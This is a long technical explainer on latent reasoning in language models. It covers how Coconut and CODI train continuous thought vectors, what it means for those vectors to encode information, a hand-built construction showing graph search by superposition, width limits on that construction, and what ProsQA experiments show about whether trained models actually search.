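# What continuous thought vectors encode during latent reasoning

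## Continuous thoughts and what it means to say they encode something

Latent reasoning is a family of methods in which a language model works through a problem in vectors instead of words. A model that reasons in words writes out its intermediate steps before it answers, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. This is called an explicit chain of thought. The models discussed here instead produce a vector at each step, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and take that vector as their next input. Such a vector is called a continuous thought. Half a dozen of them can replace dozens of written words, which saves time, and each can hold information that a single word can't, possibly including several lines of reasoning at once. The drawback is that people can't read these vectors directly, as they can a written chain of thought, although a written chain isn't always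 a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

### From words to vectors and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token $x$, the model stores an input embedding $e(x)$, a vector of $d$ numbers that represents the token as input. In GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model used in many of these experiments, $d$ is 768. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer every position can use information from the positions before it. At position $t$, the top layer outputs another vector of $d$ numbers, called the hidden state $h_t$.

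To predict the next token, the model multiplies $h_t$ by an output matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product $Wh_t$ is a list of scores, and a token's score is high when $h_t$ points in the direction of its row. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t)$ gives a probability for each token. A decoding rule then picks one token, such as the most probable. The model appends that token's embedding to the input and repeats the process.

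A good deal goes missing at the moment of picking. The hidden state had 768 coordinates, and the new input carries only the identity of one token. (Later positions can still draw on the internal states at earlier ones, so the loss is not total.)

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the picking. Their method, Coconut, takes $h_t$ and uses it directly as the next input embedding, with no $W$, no softmax and no lookup in between. The swap is possible because hidden states and embeddings have the same length, and because a final normalisation layer keeps $h_t$ from growing too large. A special marker after the question switches the model into this latent mode and a second marker switches it back to words. If the first marker sits at position $i$, the input during latent reasoning is

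$$E_t = [e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}].$$

Hao and colleagues tried two ways of deciding when to end latent mode, a small classifier and a fixed number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so they used a fixed number. The model outputs no words in latent mode. An observer can still compute $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t)$ to see which words a thought makes most likely, but the model doesn't use that calculation in its reasoning.

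### How Coconut learns

Ordinary pretraining gives a model no practice in receiving its own hidden state as input, so Hao and colleagues teach it in stages with the help of written solutions. For arithmetic, these come from GSM8k-Aug, a set of about 385,000 school word problems that earlier researchers made by having GPT-4 extend the smaller GSM8k collection. The solutions contain only equations. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) includes a short example from the test set. Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 minutes to solve a sudoku. How long does she spend solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus? The reference solution, the written steps supplied with the problem, is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70.

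Suppose this were a training problem. In the initial stage, the model learns to write the whole solution. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ continuous thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps, where $c$ is a number the experimenter chooses (two for arithmetic, one for the logic puzzles described below). At stage 1, the model reads the question, produces two thoughts, and then writes 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 and the answer. At stage 2, it produces four thoughts and writes only the last equation and the answer. At stage 3, it produces six thoughts and writes only the answer. Arithmetic training has one more stage, which keeps the six thoughts and removes any remaining written steps from longer solutions.

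The loss, which training minimizes, is the usual one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct next token. It is computed only on the text after the thoughts, so neither the question nor the thoughts contribute to it directly. Training still shapes the thoughts, because gradients from that text flow back through them. Training with $n$ thoughts requires $n + 1$ passes through the network.

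In stage 1, the model must write "30 + 40" although the 30 no longer appears in the text. It could carry 30 in a thought, or it could work out 10 × 3 again from the question as it writes. The loss is the same either way, and it has no term that compares a thought with the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues stress that the objective encourages a thought to make the rest of the reasoning easier to predict, not to compress the removed step. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, describe the same loss as encouraging the thoughts to behave like the removed words. That is a conjecture about how trained models turn out. It may be true of some, but the loss does not require it. By the last stage, training rewards only a correct answer, so a model that found the answer directly from the question and made no use of its thoughts would do equally well.

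### How CODI learns

Shen and colleagues blame Coconut's remaining weakness on the stages themselves: a model that forgets something at one stage carries the damage into the next. CODI does everything in a single run, with one model in two roles. As teacher, the model reads the question and learns to write out the solution and the answer. As student, it reads the same question, produces six continuous thoughts, and learns to give the answer. The total loss is a weighted sum of three terms. One scores the teacher's text and one the student's answer, and the third, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$, ties the roles together. Both end with the words "The answer is:", and CODI compares their hidden states at the colon, in each of the model's $M$ layers:

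$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\right|.$$

This term pulls the student's states towards the teacher's and never the reverse. The colon is a sensible place to apply it because the next token is the answer. Shen and colleagues also argue that a written solution affects the colon's hidden state by adding a shift to it, though their derivation leaves out the softmax in attention. The student has to produce the same shift from its thoughts.

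The teacher's text leaves out the final equation. In Carmen's case, it would include 10 × 3 = 30 and 5 × 8 = 40 but not 30 + 40 = 70. Otherwise, the hidden state at the colon could just copy the 70. With GPT-2 on GSM8k, accuracy falls from 43.7% to 31.7% when the last step stays in. Without the colon term, it falls to 24.5%.

CODI also differs from Coconut in that it passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network and a normalisation before feeding it back into the model. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods with one formula, in which the next input is $g(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the hidden state and $g$ is the small network in CODI but leaves $h_t$ unchanged in Coconut. Removing the network lowers CODI's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

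CODI also trains the thoughts without giving them targets of their own. Its training constrains the hidden state at the colon, after all six thoughts, and doesn't specify what each thought should do or whether a given thought does anything.

Two similar methods are easy to confuse with this one. Soft tokens are averages of word embeddings, weighted by the model's next-word probabilities. Recurrent-depth models run the same layers repeatedly at one position instead of adding new positions to the sequence.

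### The logic puzzles

Carmen's problem involves little search. The suggestion that a continuous thought might hold several options at once came from puzzles with invented category names, where a solver can take wrong turns.

ProntoQA, by Saparov and He, asks true-or-false questions. One problem states, among much else, that Stella is a zumpus, zumpuses are gorpuses, gorpuses are rompuses, rompuses are yumpuses, each yumpus is a lorpus and every lorpus is floral. True or false: Stella is not floral? (False.)

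Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to have more distracting branches. One problem includes the statements "Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus," mixed in with twenty others, and asks, "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The statements form a graph, with an arrow for each "is a", and the task is to find the only one of the two categories that can be reached by following the arrows from Tom. The graphs average 23 nodes and 36 arrows, and the shortest route to the answer averages 3.8 steps. The procedure that generates them also keeps the two categories' ancestors partly separate and balances the sizes of the groups, to make shortcuts harder.

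Arrows lead from Tom to terpus and dumpus. Dumpus is a dead end, but terpus leads to fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus. A model that reasons in words has to pick one of these four, and if it picks fompus, it is heading for yerpus, another dead end. Breadth-first search avoids this choice by keeping all the nodes it has just reached, called the search frontier, and expanding them together.

### Superposition, and mere uncertainty

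Superposition in this literature means that one vector represents several candidate next steps or partial solutions at once. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) formally defines it as a hidden state encoding, in terms of tokens, a distribution over multiple candidate continuations. After two steps of Tom's puzzle, such a vector might represent fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus together. One simple way to construct it is to add their embeddings and rescale the sum. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory on such sums.

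Interpretability researchers use "superposition" in a different sense. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), it refers to networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of that work, measures it by the number of features one can read back per dimension. This sense concerns how a network fits all its features into its dimensions, whereas superposition in the reasoning sense concerns what one vector holds on one problem.

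Superposition is harder to distinguish from plain uncertainty. Every language model often spreads probability over several next words, and much of that spread has nothing to do with reasoning. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined uncertain predictions in a model running on soft tokens, the probability seemed to be split between prepositions or punctuation marks, not between the entities that mattered. Their formal definition, taken literally, would count such a case as superposition. To support a claim of parallel search, the alternatives must also be different moves in the problem, and the wrong moves must be present alongside the right one. Aswal and colleagues point out that probability concentrated on nodes that lead to the target is no sign of superposition. Later steps should also carry the alternatives forward. If a thought holds Tom's four candidates as a search frontier, the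 next thought should contain both yerpus and lempus, the new nodes they lead to. A model that gives brimpus 60% probability and does nothing with the other three candidates is only uncertain.

### Present, readable, used, needed

The claim that one of the thoughts in Carmen's problem encodes the 30 could mean four things, and each needs different experiments to support it.

It could mean that the information is *present*, so that some function, however complicated, recovers 30 from the vector. Researchers look for this with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a chosen quantity from hidden vectors. Presence is a weak requirement. Carmen's question meets it, because anyone who can multiply can get 30 from it, and so does any vector that preserves the 10 and the 3. A powerful probe may also compute 30 itself instead of reading it from the vector. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov,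 2021) reviews a control for this in which experimenters scramble the labels; a probe that still scores well must be memorising.

Saying that the information is *readable* is a stronger claim, because it means some simple method can extract it. A linear probe, which is little more than one matrix multiplication, tests whether a quantity is linearly accessible. Vocabulary projection, which multiplies the thought by $W$ and lists the favoured words, needs no training. If a method fails, the information may be absent or the method may be too weak, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. If it succeeds, the result still needs a comparison, because probes pick up a surprising amount even from networks with random weights. For comparison, Aswal and colleagues apply their readouts to a model that went through Coconut's stages with fixed learned tokens in place of thoughts. If the same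 pattern appears in that model, the feedback of hidden states cannot explain it.

Even if a probe can recover the 30, the model may not *use* it. Belinkov counts this as a main limitation of probing, because the experimenter trains the probe separately from the model, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) adds that a network can encode a property incidentally. To show that the model uses the number, an experimenter has to intervene on the thought. In activation patching, they might run the model on a version of the problem with 4 crosswords, copy the thought that seems to hold 40 into the original run, and see whether the answer changes from 70 to 80. An answer of 80 would be good evidence that the model uses the number, while an answer of 12 would show only that the vector affects the answer somehow.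 *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats every latent step as a variable that the experimenter can set.

Finally, the model may or may not *need* the thought. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe remove thoughts by inserting the closing marker early, so that the model has to answer after fewer thoughts or none, and check whether the answer stays the same. If it does, the missing thoughts were not necessary on that problem, but they may still influence the answer when they are present. Aswal and colleagues observe that networks often have several routes to the same output, so another route can take over when a thought is removed. If accuracy drops, the model needed something at those positions, but that could be the 30 or just the extra computation.

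Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude from this that researchers should show that a model needs its continuous thoughts on a dataset before interpreting what those thoughts contain. Aswal and colleagues prefer to measure how strongly each thought affects the output, because they hold that influence comes in degrees and a removal test can miss it.

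## What one vector can hold: the mathematical construction

Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer can search a graph by carrying a sum of embeddings from step to step. They chose the weights of a two-layer network by hand instead of training it, and fed its output back as its next input, as Coconut does. They showed that each continuous thought then equals the sum of the embeddings of all the nodes the search has reached. One vector can therefore hold several candidates at once in a form the network can use, though this construction needs a very wide vector.

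### The task and the lemma

The task reduces ProsQA to its graph, with a root node $r$ replacing Tom and two candidate nodes replacing the two categories. Each node has its own token. The prompt begins with a start marker and lists each directed edge as three tokens (source, target and an end-of-edge marker), followed by a question marker, the two candidates, a reasoning marker and the root. A graph with $m$ edges therefore takes $3m + 6$ tokens. The root comes last so that its embedding can serve as thought zero.

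Write $u_v$ for the embedding of node $v$. Zhu and colleagues assume that the embeddings are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and the dot product of any two different ones is 0. Let $V_c$ be the set of nodes within $c$ steps of $r$, including $r$ itself, and let $|V_c|$ be their number. Their Lemma 2 states that some choice of weights makes the $c$-th thought

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v \in V_c} u_v.$$

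Dividing by the square root keeps the thought at length 1. To test whether a node is in the sum, one takes the dot product of its embedding with $t_c$. All the other terms vanish, so a node that the search has reached scores $1/\sqrt{|V_c|}$ and any other node scores 0. The sum covers every node reached so far, not only the search frontier, because nodes stay in the sum once they enter.

### How two layers advance the search by one step

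The proof is by induction. Thought zero is $u_r$, which fits the formula because $V_0$ contains only $r$. The inductive step is to show that the network turns $t_c$ into $t_{c+1}$.

Both layers do this with attention. An attention head takes the dot product of the current position's query vector with the key vector of each position up to and including the current one, turns these dot products into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the value vectors. Zhu and colleagues divide every vector in the network into four blocks: one for position, two empty buffers, and one for content, which starts out holding the token's embedding.

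Layer 1 records each edge's source and target at the marker that closes the edge. Each of the layer's five heads responds to one kind of token by attending a fixed number of positions back and copying the content there. At any other token, the head attends to the start marker and discards its content. Heads can attend to a fixed offset because the position codes consist of sines and cosines, so a shift of $\ell$ places is the same rotation anywhere in the sequence. At each edge marker, one head copies the source into the first buffer and another copies the target into the second. Two more heads copy the candidates onto the reasoning marker, and the fifth acts only at the answer marker at the end. The thoughts pass through layer 1 unchanged.

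Layer 2 has a single head, which performs the search. The query is the current thought, and the key for each edge marker is its source multiplied by a large constant $\tau$. Their dot product is $\tau/\sqrt{3|V_c|}$ if the source is in the sum and 0 if it isn't. The 3 appears because each edge marker now contains three embeddings, which normalisation scales to a total length of 1. When $\tau$ is large enough, the softmax spreads almost all the attention evenly over the edges whose source the search has already reached. Each edge's value is its target, so the head returns the average of those targets, and the network adds it to the current thought.

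The result contains the right nodes, but those already present weigh more than new ones, and traces of irrelevant tokens leak in because a softmax never gives exactly zero. The feed-forward layer corrects both problems. It first takes the dot product of its input with every embedding in the vocabulary, which gives one number per token. A step function then turns each number into 1 if it is at least a threshold $\varepsilon$ and into 0 otherwise, and a second matrix converts the ones back into a sum of embeddings. Dividing this sum by $\sqrt{|V_{c+1}|}$ normalises it and gives $t_{c+1}$.

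For a graph with $n$ nodes, Zhu and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 1/(4n)$ and keep the noise below $1/(16n)$. That threshold is too high for some graphs with many more edges than nodes, because a new node's share of the attention shrinks as the number of competing edges grows. The argument works with a lower threshold and a larger $\tau$ to keep the noise below it.

### A worked example

Take a graph with the edges $r \to a$, $r \to b$, $a \to c$, $b \to d$ and $x \to e$. The candidates are $d$ and $e$. The first two thoughts are

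$$t_0 = u_r, \qquad t_1 = \frac{u_r + u_a + u_b}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

To produce $t_2$, the head in layer 2 attends to edges whose source is $r$, $a$ or $b$. There are four, so each gets a quarter of the attention and adds its target with a weight of $1/(4\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.144. The fifth edge starts at $x$, which is not in the sum, so $e$ gets almost no weight. The weights develop as follows.

| Node | In $t_1$ | After attention | After the filter | In $t_2$ |
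|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1 | 0.447 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0.577 | 0.722 | 1 | 0.447 |
| $c$, $d$ | 0 | 0.144 | 1 | 0.447 |
| $x$, $e$ | 0 | about 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second thought is therefore

$$t_2 = \frac{u_r + u_a + u_b + u_c + u_d}{\sqrt{5}},$$

in which $d$ scores $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.447$ and $e$ scores 0. A third thought would be identical to the second, because no arrow leads out of these five nodes. However long the network goes on, $e$ never enters.

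To output its answer, the network uses an answer marker placed after the last thought. In layer 1, this marker copies the last thought into one of its buffers. In layer 2, it attends to the reasoning marker and adds the two candidates held there. The filter then gives one point to each node in the thought and one more point to each candidate. Since $d$ is both in the thought and a candidate, it has two points, while $e$, $r$, $a$, $b$, $c$ and the marker itself have one each. After normalisation, $d$ scores $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$ and everything else that is present scores 0.32, so the network outputs $d$.

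A written chain that starts with $a$ can only continue to $c$, a dead end, so it never reaches $d$ unless the model goes back and tries $b$. If the model chooses between $a$ and $b$ at random, it goes wrong half the time. It could also work backwards from the candidates, which is easy on this graph because only $b$ leads to $d$ and only $r$ leads to $b$. Where arrows branch in both directions, a model writing out a chain has to guess no matter which end it starts from.

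The sum also doesn't record which edges lead to each node. If the middle edges were $a \to d$ and $b \to c$ instead, both thoughts would be exactly the same, because the same nodes would be within one step and within two. Zhu and colleagues describe a thought as a superposition of search traces, but the lemma establishes only a superposition of nodes. The thoughts are enough to determine that $d$ is reachable, but the network would have to go back to the list of edges to find the path.

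### How much better than words?

Theorem 1 in Zhu and colleagues combines these pieces. It shows that, for any fixed maximum input length and a maximum number of nodes smaller than the vocabulary, a single set of weights lets a two-layer transformer give the right answer for every graph within those limits. The width of its vectors grows in proportion to the vocabulary, and the number of thoughts only has to be at least the graph's diameter $D$, the length of the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes. The construction works with two standard position encodings, sinusoidal and rotary, whereas earlier theoretical work often relied on encodings built for one problem.

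The best result that Zhu and colleagues cite for written reasoning is Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a constant-depth transformer can solve reachability with $O(n^2)$ written steps. For a graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 5, that is on the order of 10,000 tokens, compared with five continuous thoughts. But $O(n^2)$ is an upper bound, so a much shorter written chain might also be enough. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a lower bound to future work, so their theorem doesn't prove a strict separation between continuous and written reasoning.

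The gap may be smaller than this, because a written chain can also search breadth-first by listing the nodes it reaches one at a time, such as $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$. If its network had the same large width as the one in the theorem and a few more layers, it could sum the nodes already written in its hidden state, find the edges that lead out of them, and write one new node at each step. That would take about $n$ steps, not $n^2$. This is only a sketch, but it suggests that the relevant comparison is between $D$ and $n$ steps. Continuous thoughts would keep a large advantage on broad, shallow graphs and almost none on a graph that is a single long path.

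*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves that written chains need a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of edges, in an abstract model where only a fixed amount of information can pass from the earlier part of the text to the later part. The proof constructs pairs of inputs that have different answers but pass the same information to the later part, so the model must get one of each pair wrong. This lower bound does not automatically apply to written chains from Zhu and colleagues' network, where the amount of information that can pass grows with the vocabulary.

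Written reasoning also has an advantage over latent reasoning, because its tokens can be sampled at random, whereas Coconut's thoughts follow deterministically from the question. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) points out that this randomness lets a written chain do approximate counting and sampling, and argues that latent reasoning is therefore not stronger in every respect.

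### The price in width

A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ orthonormal vectors. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the content block alone would need about 50,000 coordinates, and the buffers would need as many again, but GPT-2 small has only 768 in total. Zhu and colleagues note that the blocks could share space if their directions were only almost perpendicular. The same relaxation could apply to the embeddings, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Zhu and colleagues do not calculate what would be lost, but the calculation is short.

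Let the embeddings be independent random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and let a thought hold $k$ nodes, a set $S$, so that $t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i \in S} u_i$. For a node $j$ in $S$, the score is

$$\langle t, u_j \rangle = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i \in S,\, i \neq j} \langle u_i, u_j \rangle.$$

The first term is the signal. The rest is interference from the other nodes. The dot product of two random unit vectors has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so the interference has variance $(k-1)/(kd)$ and a typical size just under $1/\sqrt{d}$. A node outside $S$ has no signal and a noise of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about

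$$\frac{1/\sqrt{k}}{1/\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}.$$

With dimension $d = 768$, the noise is about 0.036. Five nodes, as in $t_2$, each have a signal of 0.447, twelve times the noise, so the candidates $d$ and $e$ are easy to tell apart. With 100 nodes, each signal is 0.1, only 2.8 times the noise. The noise in the two candidates' scores combines to about 0.051, so the wrong candidate scores higher roughly once in forty times.

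Listing everything in a thought is harder than comparing two named candidates. Among 50,000 absent tokens, the largest accidental score will usually be a little over four times the typical noise. Once a thought holds more than about forty nodes, a typical node in it scores lower than the highest-scoring absent token. The filter in the feed-forward layer has to separate present tokens from absent ones across the entire vocabulary at every step, and any mistake carries into the next thought.

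The construction as written would reach a limit sooner than that. New nodes enter through the attention average, so when $q$ edges compete, a new node has a weight of only $1/(\sqrt{3}\,q)$. With $d = 768$, that weight falls to the noise level at 16 edges, less than half the number in an average ProsQA graph. This limit is less basic than the square-root one because a network could compensate by scaling up the attention head's output, but these weights would not work unchanged in a model of ordinary width.

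The construction makes two idealisations besides width. It uses a step function, which provides no useful gradient for training because its slope is zero almost everywhere; GPT-2 uses a smooth function instead. Its feed-forward layers also replace the vector they receive, whereas those in a standard transformer add to it. Neither difference looks like a serious problem, since a steep smooth function can approximate a step, but both are further reasons not to expect a trained model to match the formula exactly.

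### Following many sums at once

*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) studies the same trade-off with a different method and task. Its continuous tokens are soft tokens, which are weighted averages of word embeddings, rather than Coconut's raw hidden states. The task is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1, 4, the best choice is $-2 - 1 + 4 = 1$.

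A written solution records one running total per step: $-2$, $-3$, $1$. The first two totals don't show that this is the right path, because that depends on the last number. A continuous solution can represent all the possible totals at each step. Its first token is the average of the embeddings for 2 and $-2$, and its second is the average of those for $-3$, $-1$, 1 and 3. The model selects 1 only at the last step.

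Gozeten and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task this way. Their construction encodes each number as sines and cosines, so that adding or subtracting the next number is a rotation, and stores all $2^k$ running totals at step $k$ without overlap. Because each total is stored separately, the required width doubles with each extra number. The task is closely related to the subset sum problem, which is known to be hard, and the construction handles this difficulty by using more width to take fewer steps.

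They also give a general bound. To represent any $B$ states out of $v$ possible ones in a form that survives small errors, a vector needs a width of

$$d = \Omega\!\left(B \log\frac{v}{B}\right)$$

in the worst case. The reasoning is a matter of counting. There are $\binom{v}{B}$ ways to choose the states, naming one of those ways takes about $B\log_2(v/B)$ bits, and a vector that has to tolerate errors can carry only a number of bits proportional to its width. A single written token carries at most $\log_2 v$ bits, which is about 16 for GPT-2. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the contrast between the two kinds of reasoning in similar terms, as a difference in the bandwidth of the intermediate steps.

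The bound fits the calculation for random embeddings, where the number of nodes that a thought can reliably list also grows roughly as the width divided by a logarithm. A search may reach half of a graph's nodes, and with $B = v/2$ the bound grows in direct proportion to $v$. So for large graphs on which the search may reach any set of nodes, a width proportional to the size of the graph seems unavoidable. The construction in Zhu and colleagues' theorem could still be somewhat narrower, because the embeddings of tokens that aren't nodes don't need perpendicular directions of their own.

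Gozeten and colleagues tested the trade-off by training small two-layer models on lists of four numbers between 1 and 9. They set the target for each continuous token to an average over the running totals of the best $B$ of the 16 sign assignments. With $B = 1$, this is ordinary written reasoning. Accuracy on the final answer, in percent, was as follows.

| Assignments tracked | Width 16 | Width 24 | Width 32 |
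|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 70.4 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 55.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |

At width 16, tracking 8 assignments works best, and tracking all of them is no better than tracking one. At width 24 and above, tracking all of them does about as well as tracking fewer, or better. Each of these tokens holds at most eight different totals, because three numbers allow only eight combinations of signs. Even with so few totals, random embeddings at width 32 would give a signal only twice the noise, which is hardly enough for 99% accuracy. Either training arranges the embeddings better than chance would, or the model relies on the four numbers in the prompt, which it can still attend to.

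These models learned to hold many totals because the experimenters computed the totals and trained the models to reproduce them. Coconut's training includes no such targets. On the same task, at width 32, a Coconut model reached 92.6% accuracy, better than written reasoning but worse than the models with explicit targets. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether it tracked totals in parallel.

Gozeten and colleagues also compare parallel tracking with sampling written chains. They assume that a mixture of tokens leads to the corresponding mixture of next steps, so in the worked example, half of $a$ and half of $b$ would lead to half of $c$ and half of $d$. Under this assumption, a continuous chain computes in one run the exact average over all the written chains that the model might have sampled. They also analyse a version that averages $K$ sampled tokens at each step, and find that one such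 run is equivalent to about $K$ separate written chains. Parallel tracking therefore reduces the number of runs needed, but repeated sampling would eventually find the same nodes.

This kind of averaging also preserves imbalances. If $b$ had ten outgoing arrows instead of one, and the model divided its probability evenly, $d$ would hold a twentieth of the total while $c$ held a half. Zhu and colleagues' filter, a step function, removes that difference by giving every node that passes it the same weight. This makes the filter as important as the superposition for a search that must not lose the one node that matters.

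### From possible weights to learned ones

In the hand-built network, the thought meets all four standards for claims about encoding. Node $d$ is present in $t_2$, and a single dot product reads it out. The network uses it, since replacing $d$ with $e$ in the sum changes the answer to $e$. The network also needs $t_2$, because the two candidates tie with one point each if the answer marker comes straight after $t_1$.

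Each trained model still needs these tests, because the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training can settle on any weights that lower the loss. On a finite collection of puzzles, many different settings will do that, including some that ignore the thoughts, and Coconut's loss contains no term for nodes off the correct path. Zhu and colleagues did find higher scores for reachable nodes in a two-layer model that they trained from scratch, though the nodes were weighted unequally. A pretrained model with crowded embeddings is a less favourable case. A negative result would not rule out a stored set of nodes, because a network can store the set in a code that is not a sum of its input embeddings, and dot products with those embeddings could then miss it.

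## What the model says when it is made to speak after a few thoughts

The claim that a trained model searches breadth-first predates the theorem. Hao and colleagues made it in December 2024 and kept it in their August 2026 revision. They based it on an experiment in which they cut the latent phase short, had the model finish its solution in words, and treated those words as evidence of the search so far. But a model that was merely unsure would behave in much the same way, and the paper's accuracy figures give a separate reason to doubt that the latent thoughts carry out the search.

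### Stopping after *k* thoughts

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA in six stages because the longest solutions have six steps. At test time, they placed the marker that ends latent mode after $k$ thoughts, trying every $k$ from 0 to 6 with the same trained weights. The model should then write out the rest of the solution from step $k+1$.

The solution path runs from Tom through terpus and brimpus to lempus. After one thought, the model should continue with "Every terpus is a brimpus", so the first category it names is the node that the replaced step would have reached. The probabilities it gives to the possible names form a distribution over where the search might be. Each name spans several tokens, so Hao and colleagues multiply the tokens' probabilities to get the name's probability. They interpret this probability as an implicit value, the model's estimate of the node's potential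 to lead to the answer.

The experiment requires a model that can still continue from only a few thoughts. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, found that a standard Coconut model trained on arithmetic often jumps straight to the answer when it gets fewer thoughts than usual, probably because the last training stages overwrite the earlier ones. Hao and colleagues avoided this by mixing in data from other stages with probability 0.3.

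### The latent search tree

In their case study, the question is whether Alex is a gorpus or a bompus. (The puzzles reuse invented names, so this lempus is unrelated to Tom's.) The correct route runs from Alex through grimpus and rorpus to bompus. A model trained on explicit chains of thought starts with lempus, reaches a dead end, and makes up a rule that every yumpus is a rempus. After one thought, Coconut also starts with lempus and ends at a category that is neither option. After two thoughts, it answers correctly.

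| | Probability of the first category named |
|---|---|
| After one thought | lempus 0.33, grimpus 0.32, zhorpus 0.16, sterpus 0.01 |
| After two thoughts | rorpus 0.87 |

Rorpus is a child of grimpus, not lempus, so writing "lempus" as the first step would have put the model on the wrong branch. Leaving the step unwritten kept the grimpus branch available. Hao and colleagues interpret these numbers as a search tree in which the first thought eliminates sterpus and leaves three candidates, and the second selects one of their children.

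Lempus leads by one percentage point, so a model that sampled its words would have started with grimpus almost as often. The second row doesn't look much like a search frontier, because all the other nodes two steps from Alex together get at most 0.13, whereas the hand-built network would give every node it had reached the same weight.

Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the whole test set. For each puzzle, they ranked the candidates by probability and summed the probabilities of the top one, top two and top three. If the model always put nearly all the probability on one candidate, all three sums would be close to 1. After the first thought there are clear gaps between the sums, which they interpret as a sign of parallel exploration. The gaps are narrower after the second thought, which they interpret as growing certainty.

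Breadth-first search alone would widen the spread of probability in many puzzles, because the frontier usually grows at first, as it does in Tom's puzzle, from two nodes to four. If the model is searching at all, the narrowing therefore suggests that it prunes heavily. Some of the spread may also come from puzzles with more than one right move. The average ProsQA graph has 1.6 shortest routes to the answer, and a model that identified two equally good first steps would still have to split its probability between them.

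Dilgren and Wiegreffe object that the analysis never identifies the top candidate, which they argue is the model's final answer. If so, the narrowing shows that the model settles on its answer early. Their reading doesn't fit Alex's puzzle, where the leading candidates are lempus and rorpus and the answer is bompus. But when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the thoughts themselves instead of the continuation, they found that the answer dominated from the first latent step. Both observations could hold if the model favours the answer internally but writes an intermediate category because it was trained to write a step next.

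### Accuracy with and without thoughts

Hao and colleagues also trained models with parts of the method missing. One replaced the thoughts with pause tokens, which are copies of a single learned vector. Another went through the same training stages, but nothing replaced the written steps that were removed. The table gives the accuracy of each model on ProsQA, where guessing between the two options would score 50%.

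| Model | Written steps removed in stages? | Between question and answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | No | Nothing | 76.7 |
| Explicit chain of thought | No | Written steps | 77.5 |
| Coconut without stages | No | Thoughts | 76.1 |
| Stages without thoughts | Yes | Nothing | 95.5 |
| Stages with pause tokens | Yes | Pause tokens | 96.6 |
| Coconut | Yes | Thoughts | 97.0 |
| iCoT | Yes, token by token | Nothing | 98.2 |

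Staged training accounts for the difference between the high and low scores. Without it, models that use thoughts do no better than models that answer directly. Among models trained in stages, those with thoughts score 1.5 points higher than those with no thoughts (seven or eight of the 500 test puzzles) and 0.4 points higher than those with pause tokens (two puzzles). The paper reports a variation of 0.3 to 1.1 points for these models, so the difference from pause tokens could easily be noise. The best score comes from iCoT, an earlier method by Deng and colleagues that doesn't use thoughts.

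Pause tokens matter for the search hypothesis because they give the model extra positions to compute in without the feedback that the hand-built network's search depends on. A pause token can't supply that feedback because it is the same vector every time. The model without thoughts doesn't have the extra positions either, so it must solve its 95.5% of the puzzles, whether by a search or a shortcut, while it processes the question and writes the answer.

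Hao and colleagues infer from these results that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on such tasks. The results also show that high accuracy on ProsQA is not evidence of search in the thoughts. They don't prove that Coconut ignores its thoughts, because each row is a separately trained model, and one model may search with its thoughts while another searches within its layers. Later experiments test this directly by deleting the thoughts from an already trained Coconut model.

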